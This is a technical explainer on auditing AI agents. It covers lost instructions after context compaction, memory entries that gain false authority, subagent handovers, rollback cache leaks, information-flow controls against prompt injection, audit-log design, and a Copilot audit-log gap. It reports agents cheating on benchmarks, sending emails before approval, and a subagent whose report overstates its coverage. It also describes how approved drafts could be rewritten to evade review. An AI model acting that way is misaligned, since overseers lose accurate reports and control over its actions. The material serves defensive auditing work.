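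Task scores mostly changed little when the researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average at the low end, and at most twice at the high end. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 at the higher thresholds but 0.38 at the lowest. Its ProgramBench score stayed roughly flat, even though its summaries there had lost nearly all the rules.

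After a compaction, the agent can continue working towards a benchmark's fixed goal because its progress is saved in files. It can reread its code, run it, and work out what remains to be done. But the rule about the internet isn't in any file. The score counts passed tests, even if the agent copied the program from the internet, so two compaction methods could get the same score while one keeps every rule and the other keeps none. Similarly, in the contract run, the drafts are in a file but the two conditions were only in the conversation.

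In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why it started. They suggest that cheating may even cause the rules to go missing, since an agent that is breaking a rule is unlikely to restate it. The inbox experiment is better evidence that lost instructions lead to violations, but it used only one model. A company's own test should run long enough to trigger several compactions and count broken rules separately from completed work.

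### Keeping instructions out of the summary

Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a small model reads each user message and copies any constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the setting. In a test with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, the share of answers that complied with the constraints rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing took 0.03 seconds for a conversation with one user message and at most 13 seconds in the chat setting, where conversations averaged 257 user messages.

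With so little overhead, there is little reason not to do it. The extractor reads only what the user writes, so text on a web page cannot add a false rule to the list, but the extractor would also miss a condition in a policy document that the agent retrieved. The list also needs updating. For example, a manager who settles with Halden will want to end that exclusion.

Replacing old tool results with placeholders, instead of summarising everything, keeps the user's own words in the context. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this approach solved as many coding tasks as summarising did, at lower cost.

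Code is safer than either for an important condition. Claude Code lets users set permission rules for its tools, and the harness applies them to each call. If the email tool requires approval, the approval step remains even when every summary omits the manager's instruction.

### Merging memories

A summary normally serves one run, but many assistants also keep a *memory*, a store of facts, preferences and rules that later runs can use. The software that writes it extracts short statements from conversations and merges them. Suppose a supplier writes on its web page that its customers accept automatic renewal, and the agent stores "The company accepts automatic renewal". The entry would read the same if the manager had said it, so an agent that finds it a month later cannot tell that nobody in the company agreed.

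Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, use the term *authority collapse* for this survival of a claim without the limits that its source placed on its use. They built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that cannot authorise the later action, such as a tool result or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested the pairs on seven ways of writing memory, six of them based on or inspired by existing memory systems, and ran each way with seven models.

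Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims gained authority, with model averages ranging from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The memory writers left out 74% of the claims, and about two thirds of the 26% they stored had gained authority. The one combination without a failure stored none of these claims, so it doesn't show how to store them safely.

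The researchers next gave agents the stripped memories and a task that depended on them. The agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the required action in 49.4% of the authorised ones, so they were evidently not distinguishing the two. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the claim could authorise reduced it to 5.8%.

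When a model assigned the labels automatically in a full run from conversation to action, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and agents completed 140 of the authorised tasks, up from 139. Completion was low in both cases, partly because the memory writer had often failed to store the necessary fact, and labels cannot restore missing facts. The benchmark applies a simple policy in which nothing from a tool can authorise an action, whereas a real company would probably want to trust its own contract register more than a supplier's website.

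For each memory entry, an auditor should find the original passage and compare the claim, the person or source that made it, and the uses it permits. If an entry merges several passages, the auditor should check it against all of them. The auditor should also look for outdated entries, since Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a memory that added entries without removing old ones did worse than no memory once the facts had reversed. They recommend keeping the source conversation for as long as the memory that draws on it. If a company deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps memories for a year, auditors will be unable to compare most entries with the original conversations.

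### Handing work to a subagent

A subagent starts with the information the main agent gives it, and the main agent sees only what the subagent returns. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the main conversation receives the subagent's final result but none of its intermediate tool calls or their outputs. Data can therefore be lost both when the main agent hands over a task and when the subagent reports back.

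Say the main agent asks a subagent to check 40 contracts for unusual exit terms but doesn't pass on the instruction about Halden. The subagent opens 37 contracts, gets errors on the other three, and reports that it found no unusual terms. That report is true of the 37, but the main agent will read it as covering all 40.

An auditor has to make three comparisons here:

- The user's conditions against the instructions the subagent received. This would reveal the missing Halden rule.
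- The subagent's trace against its report. Counting the contracts it opened would reveal the three errors.
- The tools the subagent could use against the tools its job required. Unless someone restricts it, a Claude Code subagent inherits every tool available to subagents, so one that only needs to read contracts might also be able to send emails.

Claude Code can also create a *fork*, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation. Nothing in the conversation is lost when the fork takes over a task, but the conversation may be long and include untrusted text that the subagent doesn't need. Permission rules are again the more reliable protection, because Claude Code checks the subagent's own calls against them. Long chains of agents deserve more suspicion than short ones. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which faults spread further as the chain got longer, and in which retrying repeated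 the same errors.

### Rolling back

Sometimes an application lets an agent try something, rejects the attempt, and returns to an earlier point. Deleting the attempt from the transcript does not undo its other effects, such as changed files or sent emails. If the harness rewinds the contract run described in the first section to just before the 58 emails went out, the agent will see 60 contracts and no record of any email, and may email everyone again.

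The rejected text can also persist where the application doesn't show it. To save time, model servers keep a *key-value cache*, which stores the results of calculations on text they have already processed. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected attempt from the transcript but continues with the same cache.

Their agent had to deliver a sensitive file to an approved recipient. The rejected attempt contained text that named someone else. After the application removed that text, the researchers ran the final step twice with identical new input, once on the old cache and once on a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. They did this in 63 cases, covering seven families of open-weight models. The file went to the wrong recipient in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache.

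All 25 failures came from four of the seven families, and two of those failed in every case. The deleted name did not appear in the request in any of the 63 cases, so an auditor reading the requests would have found no explanation for the failures. The rollback feature of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, left the same gap because it restored the transcript correctly but doesn't control the server's cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures in five of the families from 25 to 14.

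The problem arises only if the application keeps a server session open across the rollback. Caches that look up the exact text of each request are not affected, and Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. Many products may well be safe, but it is still worth asking whether a product is affected, because rebuilding the cache or restoring an earlier copy is an easy fix. Where the provider hides the cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the whole prompt without any saved server state.

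After a rollback, the auditor should compare five things with their state before the attempt: the files, the transcript, the memory, the server's cache or session identifier, and the list of effects outside the system, such as sent messages. These outside effects usually can't be reversed, so the agent needs to know about them when it resumes.

### Labels that travel with the data

Merging memories can keep a text but lose the information about where it came from. *Information flow control* attaches that information to the data as labels, which ordinary code carries along as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

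Each piece of data has two labels. The *integrity* label marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the *confidentiality* label lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

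Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows an important action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. These checks are mainly meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a page or an email for the model to follow. No model takes part in the check, so planted instructions can't override it. However, the labels record where data came from, not whether it is true, so a wrong expiry date in a trusted register is still labelled as trusted.

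### One untrusted page in a summary

Suppose the agent has read 39 entries from the contract register, which the company labels as trusted. It then opens one supplier's web page, which is untrusted. The context is now full, so the harness compacts all 40 items into one summary. Because the page was in the model's context when it wrote the summary, any sentence could reflect it, so the whole summary becomes untrusted.

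The agent now tries to email the owners of the 39 contracts. The policy requires a trusted context, so it blocks all 39 emails or sends each to the manager for approval, although the page has nothing to do with them. Before compaction, the harness could have removed the page and continued with the register entries, but now the page is no longer a separate piece that it can remove.

Ignoring the label would defeat its purpose, but applying it strictly also blocks permitted actions. Zhan and colleagues tested a comparable rule for memory, which gives every entry the least permissive label of any source in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but the success rate of permitted actions also fell to 5.1%, compared with 53.9% when each entry had its own correct label.

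Shah and Kathrotia list four ways around the problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth, which is to ask a person to *endorse* the untrusted data.

| Remedy | Effect on the 39 emails | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise trusted and untrusted text separately | The agent can send them, provided the untrusted summary stays out of its context | An extra model call, and no direct comparison of the page with the contracts |
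| Record the source of each claim | The agent can send those that rest only on the register | More records, and mistakes if a model assigns the sources |
| Replace the page with a placeholder | The agent can send them, if nothing it wrote after reading the page remains | The agent must fetch the page again if it needs it, and the page may have changed |
| Keep the page in a variable from the start | The agent can send them | Extra steps, and difficulty with tasks that depend on the page |
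| Have a person endorse the page | The agent can send them after one approval | The protection is gone if the person overlooks a planted instruction |

FIDES can use variables to keep retrieved text away from the main model. If a user asks the assistant to send a colleague a summary of three emails, the harness stores the emails in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The main model passes that name to a second model, which has no tools and writes the summary into another variable. The main model then sends that variable's contents to the colleague. The main model never receives the emails' text, so the text cannot change the recipient, though it can still distort the summary. CaMeL, a related design, is stricter. Kolluri and colleagues explain that its plan cannot depend on results that arrive during the run, whereas FIDES lets the agent open a variable and accept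 an untrusted context.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. Systems of this type also complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the drop at up to 30%, but they consider the comparison unfair because it lets the unprotected agent act without approval, when in practice a person would have to approve many of its actions. Their own agent, which takes the policies into account when planning, cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. In one of their examples, an email lists ten tasks, and a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately.

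A variable is the best choice for the contract emails, since none of the 39 depends on the page. If the manager had asked the agent to act on whatever the supplier announced on the page, the agent would have to read it, and somebody should look at the page before the agent does.

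## Deciding what the log must contain

An auditor can compare a summary with the conversation it replaced, or a tool result with the context, only if somebody saved both while the agent was running. Nian and colleagues point out that if every entry in a log omits a field and no trace of it exists elsewhere, later analysis cannot recover it. A company therefore has to decide what to log before it knows what will go wrong. It can start with the questions an auditor would ask about a run.

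Suppose that after the incomplete mailing, the purchasing manager's company adopts a rule that once an agent has read the contract register, it may email someone outside the company only if a person has approved that email. In the next run, the agent searches the register and drafts 60 emails, 57 to employees and three to outside consultants who look after contracts. The manager approves two of the three outside drafts and is still reading the third when the agent sends all 60. The rule is only an instruction in the prompt, so no code enforces it.

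An auditor would want to know what the agent sent, what led up to it, whether it broke the rule, who was responsible, and whether the log is reliable.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part depends on a separate condition:

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Evidence needed in this run |
|---|---|---|
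| s, the action | Actions are recoverable | The recipient and text of each email |
| c, its context | The log covers the whole run | The search, the manager's review and any retries |
| ν, comply or violate | The policy is checkable | The order of events, the recipients and the approvals |
| r, the responsible party | Responsibility is traceable | The links from the email tool to the agent and the manager |
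| σ, the integrity guarantee | The evidence is intact | Protection against later edits, such as a hash chain or a signature |

A log can meet some of these conditions and fail others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary email or an attempt to get around the policy.

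The paper defines two metrics for each of the first four conditions. The table below applies them to a log that lists only the names of the tools the agent called, in order. In this run, 63 actions matter: one search, two approvals and 60 emails.

| Metric | Definition | Value for the log of tool names |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | Relevant actions in the log ÷ all relevant actions | 61 of 63, or 97% |
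| Record fidelity | Average share of the needed fields that the log preserves, over the actions it contains | 33% (the name, without the arguments or the result) |
| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred | 2 of 3, or 67% (the review is missing) |
| Gap burden | Total steps, or total time, in the missing phases | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate | Rules the log can decide ÷ all rules | 0 of 1 |
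| Audit detection latency | Time from a violation until the log is sufficient to establish it | Undefined, because the log never reveals the violation |
| Attribution completeness | Actions with a full chain of responsibility in the log ÷ all relevant actions | 0 of 63 |
| Attribution chain depth | Average number of links recovered, counting back from whatever carried out the action | About 1, when an email has 3 (tool, agent, manager) |

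The metrics come in pairs because a log can score well on one metric and still have a serious gap. The log of tool names covers 97% of the actions but lacks the detail to reconstruct any of them. A log that covers 90% of the phases may be missing one step or a thousand, and the gap burden distinguishes these cases.

Most of these metrics require information that an auditor can't get from the log under examination. The action coverage rate, for example, divides by the number of actions that happened. That number has to come from an independent source, such as the mail server's count, or from a test run in which the tester knows every action. Phase coverage has the same problem because, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that the log missed. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary.

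They call a run auditable if its metrics meet thresholds that the company sets, but give no guidance on what those should be. An average is also a weak safeguard when one action matters more than the rest. A log that omitted only the unapproved email would still score 98% for coverage.

### How one missing field blocks a verdict

The paper deals with *structural policies*, which are rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The result of checking a log against such a rule is comply, violate, or undecidable (written ⊥). It is undecidable when the log lacks something the rule depends on.

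Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let L be the log, π a rule, F the set of fields π requires, and S the steps whose records could help decide π. If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, then π(L) = ⊥.

By definition, the log can decide the rule only if the records of the steps in S together contain every field in F. None of these records contains f, so the log cannot decide the rule.

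The researchers concede that this is "not a deep result", but it has a large practical effect. Suppose four of the company's ten rules require approval. If its log has no field for approvals, all four are undecidable and the decidability rate cannot exceed 60%. Logging more events of the same kind does not raise that limit.

The proposition is slightly too strict if read literally, because the fields an auditor needs can depend on the run as well as the rule. For example, a run in which the agent sent no emails complies with the approval rule, and an auditor could establish that from tool names alone, provided the log lists every call. The converse also fails, because a log can contain every required field and still be wrong.

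Rules about meaning are harder. The paper's example is a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. A list of fields can't determine whether a particular sentence reveals such information, and the researchers leave such rules as an open problem.

A checker also needs to report all three outcomes. If it can report only "pass" or "fail", it must count every undecidable case as one or the other. Counting missing approvals as passes hides violations, and counting them as failures produces false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the checker's general rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

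### One rule, three logs

The company could have kept any of three logs of the run with the outside emails. Each permits a different verdict on the approval rule:

| Log | 57 emails to employees | 2 approved outside emails | 1 unapproved outside email | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Calls with arguments | Comply | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |
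| Calls, results, approvals and data lineage | Comply | Comply | Violate | Violate |

The log of tool names shows that 60 emails followed a search of the register, but not where they went, so anywhere from none to all 60 might have needed approval.

Once the log includes the arguments, the auditor can see who received each email. That clears the 57 sent to employees and leaves only the three outside emails to check. If all 60 had gone to employees, this log would have been enough to clear the whole run. To judge the three outside emails, the auditor still needs to know what the manager approved. This log doesn't record approvals, so it would contain none even if the manager had approved everything.

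The fullest log lets the auditor tell which emails broke the rule because it ties each approval to a particular email. If it recorded only two clicks on "approve", and each click covered one email, the auditor could conclude that at least one of the three emails broke the rule, but not which one. Each approval should also identify the exact text approved. Otherwise, an agent could get a draft approved, rewrite it, and send something the manager never saw.

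Results matter less, but they show whether the search returned any contracts and whether the mail server accepted each email. If the server had rejected the unapproved email, nothing would have left the company, and the auditor would have to decide whether the rule covers failed attempts.

This rule depends only on the order of events, so checking it doesn't strictly require *data lineage*, another name for provenance. But the company probably cares more about its contract data than about the order. Suppose the agent copies part of the register into a file, and the next day another agent, which has never opened the register, emails that file to a consultant. Checking the order of the second agent's events would reveal no violation. With lineage, an auditor can trace the email back through the file to the register.

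Even with the fullest log, an auditor would judge the third email a violation because the log shows no approval for it. That judgment is sound only if the log would have recorded any approval that was given.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

Many companies will start from the logs their products already produce. The main common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its operations. It records each operation as a *span*, with a start time, an end time and named fields. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls, retrieval and tool calls.

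By default, these spans contain little of what an auditor needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they may be sensitive and are often large. Tool arguments and results are optional too. Applied to the four versions of the contract data, the fields look like this:

| Version of the data | Field | Recorded by default? |
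|---|---|---|
| What the source held | `gen_ai.data_source.id`, which identifies a source but doesn't contain its data | Yes, where it applies |
| What the tool returned | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
| What the model received | `gen_ai.system_instructions` and `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| What the user saw | `gen_ai.output.messages`, the model's output before the host displays it | No |

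A default trace of the 60 emails would therefore resemble the log of tool names, with times and token counts added. Switching on content capture adds the recipients and text of the emails, as well as the messages the model received, in order. From those messages, an auditor could establish that 60 contracts, not 100, had reached the model.

The conventions also allow the logging software to filter or truncate messages. An auditor who finds only 60 contracts in a trace must check whether the harness cut the list before the model received it or the logging software cut it afterwards. The auditor could tell from a count of rows or characters taken before any truncation.

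Capturing content does not record approvals, because the span for a tool call has fields for the tool's name, type, description, arguments and result, but none for a person's permission. The software company TinyFish makes the same criticism in its newsletter, and adds that the conventions have nothing to tie an approval to the action it authorised. A company can add its own field, but other tools won't recognise it.

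The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository for them. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, that repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release on 21 August 2026. Existing recording software may use older versions by default, so two products in one company can produce different fields for the same event. Storing the conventions' version number with each trace is therefore sensible.

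More products are adding support for exporting telemetry. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, Copilot in VS Code exports traces, metrics and events, while Codex and Claude Code export metrics and log events. Claude Code's traces were in beta. Copilot has one setting to turn on the export and another to include content. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for its developer platform in October.

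Developers still have to connect each agent framework to the format. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes the work as finding places in the framework's code to attach the recording, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the output, and repeating this as the framework changes. The project has been testing a team of AI agents that does much of this work, while engineers review the plan and the code. Until a framework has this support, its traces may be missing entire types of events.

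### MCP messages, hooks and server logs

MCP has a logging feature that lets a server send the client messages about its operation. The server's developer chooses what to report, so these messages are not a full record of the data exchanged. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) marks the feature as deprecated from the revision of 28 July 2026. New software should not adopt it, and existing software should move to OpenTelemetry. Servers that exchange data with the client through standard input and output can instead use the standard error stream, where programs print diagnostic messages.

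In its proposal to deprecate the protocol's logging feature, Model Context Protocol argues that ordinary logging tools already do the job better and that the feature adds complexity for little value. Its documentation for Python developers confirms that nothing within the protocol replaces the feature. In its July announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) promises that the feature will keep working for at least twelve months.

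In the new revision, the client must state in every request which level of log message it wants. According to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, written for PHP developers, a request that names no level gets no log messages. A company that updated its software without adding the level could lose these messages without seeing an error.

The same revision made it easier to join logs from different systems. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that the protocol now documents fixed fields for passing a trace identifier from client to server. If both sides record the identifier, an auditor can match the host's and server's records of the same contract search.

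A log kept at the server can be quite detailed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents such a log for the MCP server that agents use to access its services. The example entry contains the exact request parameters, the response content, the caller's identity, the time and a session identifier. If the contract search ran behind such a server, the log would include the 100 rows it returned, but not the harness's later cut or the manager's approvals.

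The entries in this log are in no particular order, so an auditor has to sort them by time before testing a rule about what happened after a search. Tool names can also differ between the server and the client. For example, the server logs `retrieve_skill` for the tool that the client calls `aws___retrieve_skill`. An automatic comparison of the two logs would wrongly report calls as missing unless it allowed for the prefix.

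A company can run its own *gateway*, a program that all its agents' tool calls pass through, and log the same exchange for every server. Claude Code's hooks can also write records, which is useful for fields that the standard formats lack. For example, a hook on the email tool could save the approval number and the exact draft next to the call, if the approval system makes them available. But the company has to write and maintain the hook's script, and its records will have their own format.

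### A record for every change to the agent's data

Shah and Kathrotia argue that logs of model calls and tool calls miss important changes that happen between calls. In their design, the harness writes a record at eight kinds of *transfer*. These are reading a tool result, assembling the context, compaction, writing a memory, merging memories, taking an action, rolling back, and handing work to a subagent.

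Each record has six groups of fields: the type, position and time of the transfer; who acted and with what permission; the inputs; the outputs; the checks made and the instructions still in force; and, for actions and rollbacks, identifiers for the saved state of the system. For one of the approved emails, a record might contain:

```text
step        52, at 10:14:32
action      send_email, by the main agent for the purchasing manager
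recipient   outside the company
approval    A-2, given at 10:09 for draft 58, used once
inputs      register row 4112, from search 1; draft 58
text        fingerprint 9c1e..., full copy in the restricted store
result      accepted by the mail server
```

The log includes a count of each approval's uses because one approval can lead to several actions. If the agent crashes after sending an email, resumes from an earlier point and sends it again, both emails may carry a valid approval, but the second record would show a count of two.

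The harness itself must record the source of each input. In the replay study, one check relied on source information inside the tool output, and a single planted line of text defeated it on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed this.

Recording the instructions still in force helps an auditor see what an agent failed to do, which a list of actions alone shows poorly. If the manager asked for emails to all 140 owners, an auditor can recognise that 80 are missing only by comparing the actions with the request. Such omissions are common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of coding agents in which failures to do something required outnumbered forbidden actions.

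### A comparison on 240 runs

In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia tested their format against two simpler ones. Existing collections of agent failures don't contain the transfer records, so the researchers built a test harness and produced 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless and included approved actions, compactions, handovers and clean rollbacks. The other half contained faults from six families, with 20 runs each:

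- instructions planted in a tool result, with false information about their source
- instructions that compaction dropped or paraphrased away
- memories that gained authority when the harness merged them
- an old approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that left the model server's cache unchanged
- a subagent that exceeded its permissions or used untrusted data

For each type of log, the study measured how many of the faulty runs the log revealed (recall), how many harmless runs it wrongly flagged, and how often it led back to the exact step that caused the fault.

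| Log | Faults detected, of 120 | False alarms, of 120 | Faulty steps located, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 (23.3%) | 42 (35.0%) | 13 (10.8%) |
| Tool calls only | 20 (16.7%) | 0 | 20 (16.7%) |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 110 (91.7%) | 0 | 110 (91.7%) |
| Transfer records, with model checks added | 118 (98.3%) | 0 | 118 (98.3%) |

With the OpenTelemetry-style spans, 42 of the 70 alarms were false. The spans had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked like violations. The log of tool calls avoided these false alarms but missed five of every six faults, because most of them passed through memory, compaction or a rollback.

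Exact checks missed only ten faults, in which compaction had paraphrased an instruction. The added model checks found eight of them.

The researchers then removed groups of fields to see how much each contributed to locating the faulty step:

| Fields removed | Faulty steps located, of 120 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | – |
| Sources of inputs and outputs (lineage) | 58 | 60 |
| Approvals and cache identifiers | 78 | 40 |
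| Comparisons of text before and after a rewrite | 100 | 18 |

Lineage mattered most, but this ranking may only reflect how many families of faults the researchers wrote for each group of fields. The three losses add up to 118, the number of faults the full record located, which suggests that each fault depended on only one group of fields. The losses also match the sizes of the families: 60 is three families, 40 is two, and 18 is the last one minus the two faults that the full record missed.

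The main results have the same weakness, because Shah and Kathrotia tested the log on the failures they had designed it around. Twenty runs contained a cache fault, so a log with a field for cache identifiers would naturally do better than one without it. The test does show that the design works as intended and that ordinary tool logs can't reveal these faults, but not how often such faults occur in real use or how many others the new records would miss.

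The comparison may also understate what OpenTelemetry can do. The researchers describe current tracing formats as recording times, component roles and tool-call identifiers, but a company that turns on content capture would have much more to search. Its traces would still lack approvals and cache identifiers.

The absence of false alarms in 120 runs is also limited reassurance, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would get 250 false alarms a day. Real work would also be more varied than the test. Shah and Kathrotia call for wider trials with live models and production systems.

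The measurements of time and storage are easier to trust because they don't depend on which faults were chosen. Across 20,000 transfers, writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight types and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes. For the contract run, recording 60 email calls and their results would take about two milliseconds and 70 kilobytes.

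These figures exclude the full text that the records point to and the model calls that check meaning. The researchers have not measured the cost of those calls on real failures.

### Privacy and storage

The full text is usually the largest and most sensitive part of the log. If the company saves every tool result from the contract agent, the log becomes a second copy of much of the register, including the owners' names and addresses. More people may have access to the log than to the register. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default for reasons that include storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data.

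Logs take up so much storage partly because agents resend the whole conversation with each model call. If a conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per call, after 100 calls it contains 100,000 tokens, but a log that saves every input in full contains 5,050,000. At four characters per token, that is about 20 megabytes of log for 0.4 megabytes of distinct text. The harness can instead save each piece of the conversation once and list the identifiers of the pieces in each call, so an auditor can rebuild every context from a fraction of the data.

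Screenshots need more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that 1,000 transfers with full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. They suggest saving only the relevant part of the screen, or only the changes from one image to the next.

To reduce the sensitive content, a company can remove it, replace it or store it elsewhere. Each choice limits what a person can check later:

| What the log keeps | What an auditor can check | What the auditor loses |
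|---|---|---|
| Full text | Every recorded version, including whether a summary preserved the meaning | Nothing, but anyone with access can read it all |
| Text with personal data removed | The remaining wording | Rules that depend on the removed values |
| A derived fact, such as "recipient outside: yes" | The rule that uses this fact | Whether the software classified the recipient correctly |
| A fingerprint of the text | Whether a copy from elsewhere is identical | The text itself, if no copy survives |
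| A fingerprint and a pointer to a restricted store | The same as with full text, while the store keeps it | The text, once the store deletes it |

Removing data can bring back the missing-field problem. If the log replaces every email address with "[removed]", an auditor can no longer tell which three of the 60 emails left the company, and so can't check whether the approval rule was followed. Recording "recipient outside: yes" before removing the address fixes this without revealing who the consultants are. A company can go through its other rules the same way, and often it can record a fact like this instead of the full value. It also needs to test the code that derives each fact, since an auditor can't correct a wrong "no" without the address.

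Fingerprints are most useful when they cover small pieces. With one fingerprint for the whole tool result and another for the contract list in the context, an auditor would learn that the two differed but not how. If each row had its own fingerprint, the auditor could identify the 40 rows that the harness dropped and wouldn't need to read any of them. This works only if the harness copies rows exactly, because any change, even removing a space, changes the fingerprint. Fingerprints therefore can't show whether a summary or a page converted to Markdown is faithful to its source.

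A plain fingerprint also gives short values little protection. Anyone with the staff directory could compute the fingerprint of every address in it and look for matches in the log. Shah and Kathrotia propose *keyed hashes* for fixed identifiers, which are fingerprints that nobody can compute without a secret key. The auditor then needs access to the key, or to someone who will use it to run the comparison.

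For full text, they recommend an encrypted or access-restricted store, with pointers to it from the log. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Under its conventions, the software should upload the content even for runs that the tracing system drops to save space. However, the version from before the move still listed a common way to record the pointers as work to do. Separate storage is probably the best choice for the contract agent, because an auditor can answer most questions about approvals from the small records alone and could request the text of a few emails when the wording matters.

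Researchers do not yet know how much detail a company can remove from its logs before audits start to fail. Nian and colleagues list selective recording, redaction, encryption and fingerprints as possible ways to reconcile audits with rules on data minimisation, such as those in the European Union's GDPR, but have not established which preserve enough evidence. A company can test its own choice by staging a run in which the assistant sends one email to an outside test address without approval, then giving the reduced log to a colleague who did not see the run. If the colleague can't identify that email, the log needs another field.

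## Making sure the log is complete and unaltered

A log can have a field for everything an auditor needs and still lack an entry for the event in question. This happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Normally, when Copilot summarises a file, the customer's audit log shows that it opened the file on the user's behalf. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Copilot could summarise a file without the access appearing in the log.

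Korman describes the case in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Users could cause the omission on any file with a request about the form of the answer, without mentioning logging. An employee could have used this to read documents unnoticed. Korman found the problem by chance while testing a feature that relied on the log, so he thinks many customers' logs are probably incomplete. He gives no figure for how often it happened.

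| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes the fault at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds it and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July | Copilot's behaviour changes while Microsoft still lists the report as "reproducing" |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells Korman to expect a full fix on 17 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells him it has no plans to disclose the fault |
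| 18 August | Korman is free to publish |

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw. Korman quotes Microsoft as saying this was because customers did not have to install anything and the flaw was "important" but not "critical". According to heise's *AI assistant*, a German news report, Microsoft had promised a year earlier to issue CVE numbers for critical cloud flaws even when customers did not have to do anything. Korman accepts that the refusal fits Microsoft's policy for less serious flaws, but he disagrees with the policy.

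The fix could not restore the missing entries. A customer who never heard of the fault may still take the lack of an entry as evidence that nobody opened a file. In November 2025, Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot's audit records include references to the files it accessed, but did not mention the earlier omissions.

Some gaps have more ordinary causes. Microsoft doesn't log other companies' AI applications until the customer turns on a paid feature. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) covers Copilot records that show the user, the time and the files but not the prompt. The audit settings or the collection policy may be wrong, or the investigator may lack permission to read the text. Microsoft also documents some gaps as normal. Bertram recommends sending a harmless test prompt and looking for it in the records.

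### Choosing what writes the entry

Neither account gives the technical cause of the Copilot fault. Since the form of the answer made a difference, the entry may have depended on what Copilot showed the user instead of on the file access itself. A designer can avoid that by choosing a writer that handles the event directly:

| Writer | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own account of what it read and why | Anything it leaves out or misreports |
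| The harness | Tool calls, their results and the context | What a program does after the agent starts it |
| A gateway | Every call that passes through it | Calls by another route, and later cuts by the harness |
| The service that holds the data | Every request for that data | The user's instructions, approvals, and what the agent did next |

Suppose the contract agent runs a script that opens the register and two other spreadsheets. The harness can log the script, but it may have no record of which files the script opened. The file server can log all three files, but not that the manager asked about only one. The file server is therefore the best place to log which files were opened, but only the harness can log what the model received.

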